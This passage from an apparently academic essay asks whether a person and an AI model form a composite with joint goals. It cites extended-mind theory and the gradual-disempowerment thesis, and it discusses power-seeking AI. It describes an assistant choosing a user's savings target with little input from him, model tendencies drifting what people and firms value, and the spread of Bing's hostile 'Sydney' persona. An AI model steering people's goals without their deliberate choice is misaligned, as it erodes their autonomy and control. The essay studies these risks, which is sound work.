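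Real conversations contain some evidence that people's conduct can change while their values stay the same. Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted said afterwards that the words weren't theirs, which they could only do because their own values hadn't changed. This regret is useful because it gives people a reason to start making the decision themselves again. If Daniel takes back his spending decisions, his behaviour returns to 0.3 at once, though he may not be able to undo some of the consequences. If his goals had changed, his behaviour would stay at the new level after he gave up the assistant.

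### Whether a composite has goals

The phrase "joint goals" suggests that a person and an AI system have goals together, beyond the person's own. One way to defend this is the *extended mind* thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go. They argue that the notebook plays the role that memory plays for other people, so Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks. On their account, an object is part of someone's mind if it is reliably available and the person trusts it automatically and has built it into how they think.

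If Daniel's assistant counts as part of his mind in the same way as Otto's notebook, the £4,500 target in its memory is already his goal, even on days when he can't remember the figure. But Otto put the information in his notebook himself, whereas the assistant chose the target and Daniel accepted it mostly by not objecting. Treating the assistant as part of his mind would settle by definition whether the goal is his own.

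*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) classifies assistants as artificial agents that plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf, rather than merely as part of the user's extended mind. It does not claim that they have mental states. Noller, who treats AI as part of extended human agency, reports objections from philosophers who think such accounts are too optimistic. Slaby writes of "mind invasion", in which surroundings shape people's habits and feelings, often against their earlier inclinations. Haraldsen points out that older aids to thought, such as techniques for memorising, served their users' goals, whereas many digital products advance the interests of companies. So even if an assistant were part of Daniel's mind, it could still bring in somebody else's aims.

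A less demanding test is whether talk of a joint goal helps to predict what the pair will do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* leaves open that attributing mental states to assistants may be justified in this way, and that the same may be true of people, a view it associates with the philosopher Dennett. Suppose Daniel uses one assistant for six months and another for the next six. He saves £375 a month with the first and £150 with the second, but tells everybody the same thing about what matters to him throughout. His own goals don't predict how much he saves, but a goal attributed to each pairing does. In this sense, a pair can have a goal that the person in it would not recognise.

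This doesn't make the pair a single mind, and it is usually more informative to say who did what. Yun and colleagues divide agency in chatbot conversations into forming intentions, carrying them out, adapting and setting limits, and ask whether the human, the AI or both together did each one. Daniel formed the intention to get organised, the assistant chose the target and the deadline, and Daniel set a limit when he restored his mother's money. The assistant supplied much of the goal's content, although Daniel started the process.

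### Whether a directed system is only a tool

People can correct for an AI system's tendencies when they know what they want, just as a carpenter can correct for a saw that pulls to the left by following the line on the wood. When the teacher asks for a price list, she knows what she wants, so the usual division between her goals and the system's means works well. When Daniel asks for help with his finances, he is partly asking the assistant to set the goal, so he has nothing to check it against.

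Whether an AI system is only a tool depends on how much a request leaves open as well as on who gives the instructions. This weakens the safety argument that a person with an AI system is about as dangerous as the person alone, because the model's tendencies can affect what the two do together even if the system has no goals and the person stays in charge throughout.

Such drift would not necessarily make the pair dangerous in the way people fear a misaligned AI could be. That fear is about a system that pursues some aim consistently over time and gathers power because power helps with almost any aim. A million people who save a little more, or talk a little more about boundaries, are not pursuing a shared aim. Trhlik and colleagues found that models' preferences change with the task, which suggests that drift would leave people with various small biases rather than one coherent aim. Mazeika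 and colleagues found more consistent preferences in larger models, which weakens this argument somewhat, but a model that ranks outcomes consistently need not have any plan to bring them about.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any power-seeking. They say economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI systems take over the work, those reasons weaken. The loss of control would also spread from one system to another, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

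People's goals could stay the same throughout this process while they gradually lose the means of achieving them. Drift would make matters worse by changing what voters and customers ask for, so that fewer of them object. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to describing this drift when they discuss culture, which they say shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. The spread of harmful ideas has so far been limited because an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. Ideas that AI systems can produce and pass on would no longer face that limit.

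"Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, has persisted without any person or system planning to keep it alive. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the accounts became training material for later models. Models from other companies can now fall into the same persona after a few lines of prompting, though the harm has been small.

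Sharma and colleagues connect this account to everyday use of assistants. They argue that people will have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI systems acting alone. Suppose a firm lets an assistant draft its reports and choose its suppliers, and the results are faster and cheaper but slightly out of line with what its staff care about. Its rivals may have to do the same to stay in business. Important work would then drift away from people's values through firms' actions alone, which would also affect people who never used an assistant.

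Jedlička's criticism applies here, because it examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues in detail. Staff, customers and legislators can object to what such firms do, and Jedlička thinks the conflict may start well before AI systems can replace most people, because people will react to what they expect to happen. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance as well, but they think competition will eventually displace those who resist.
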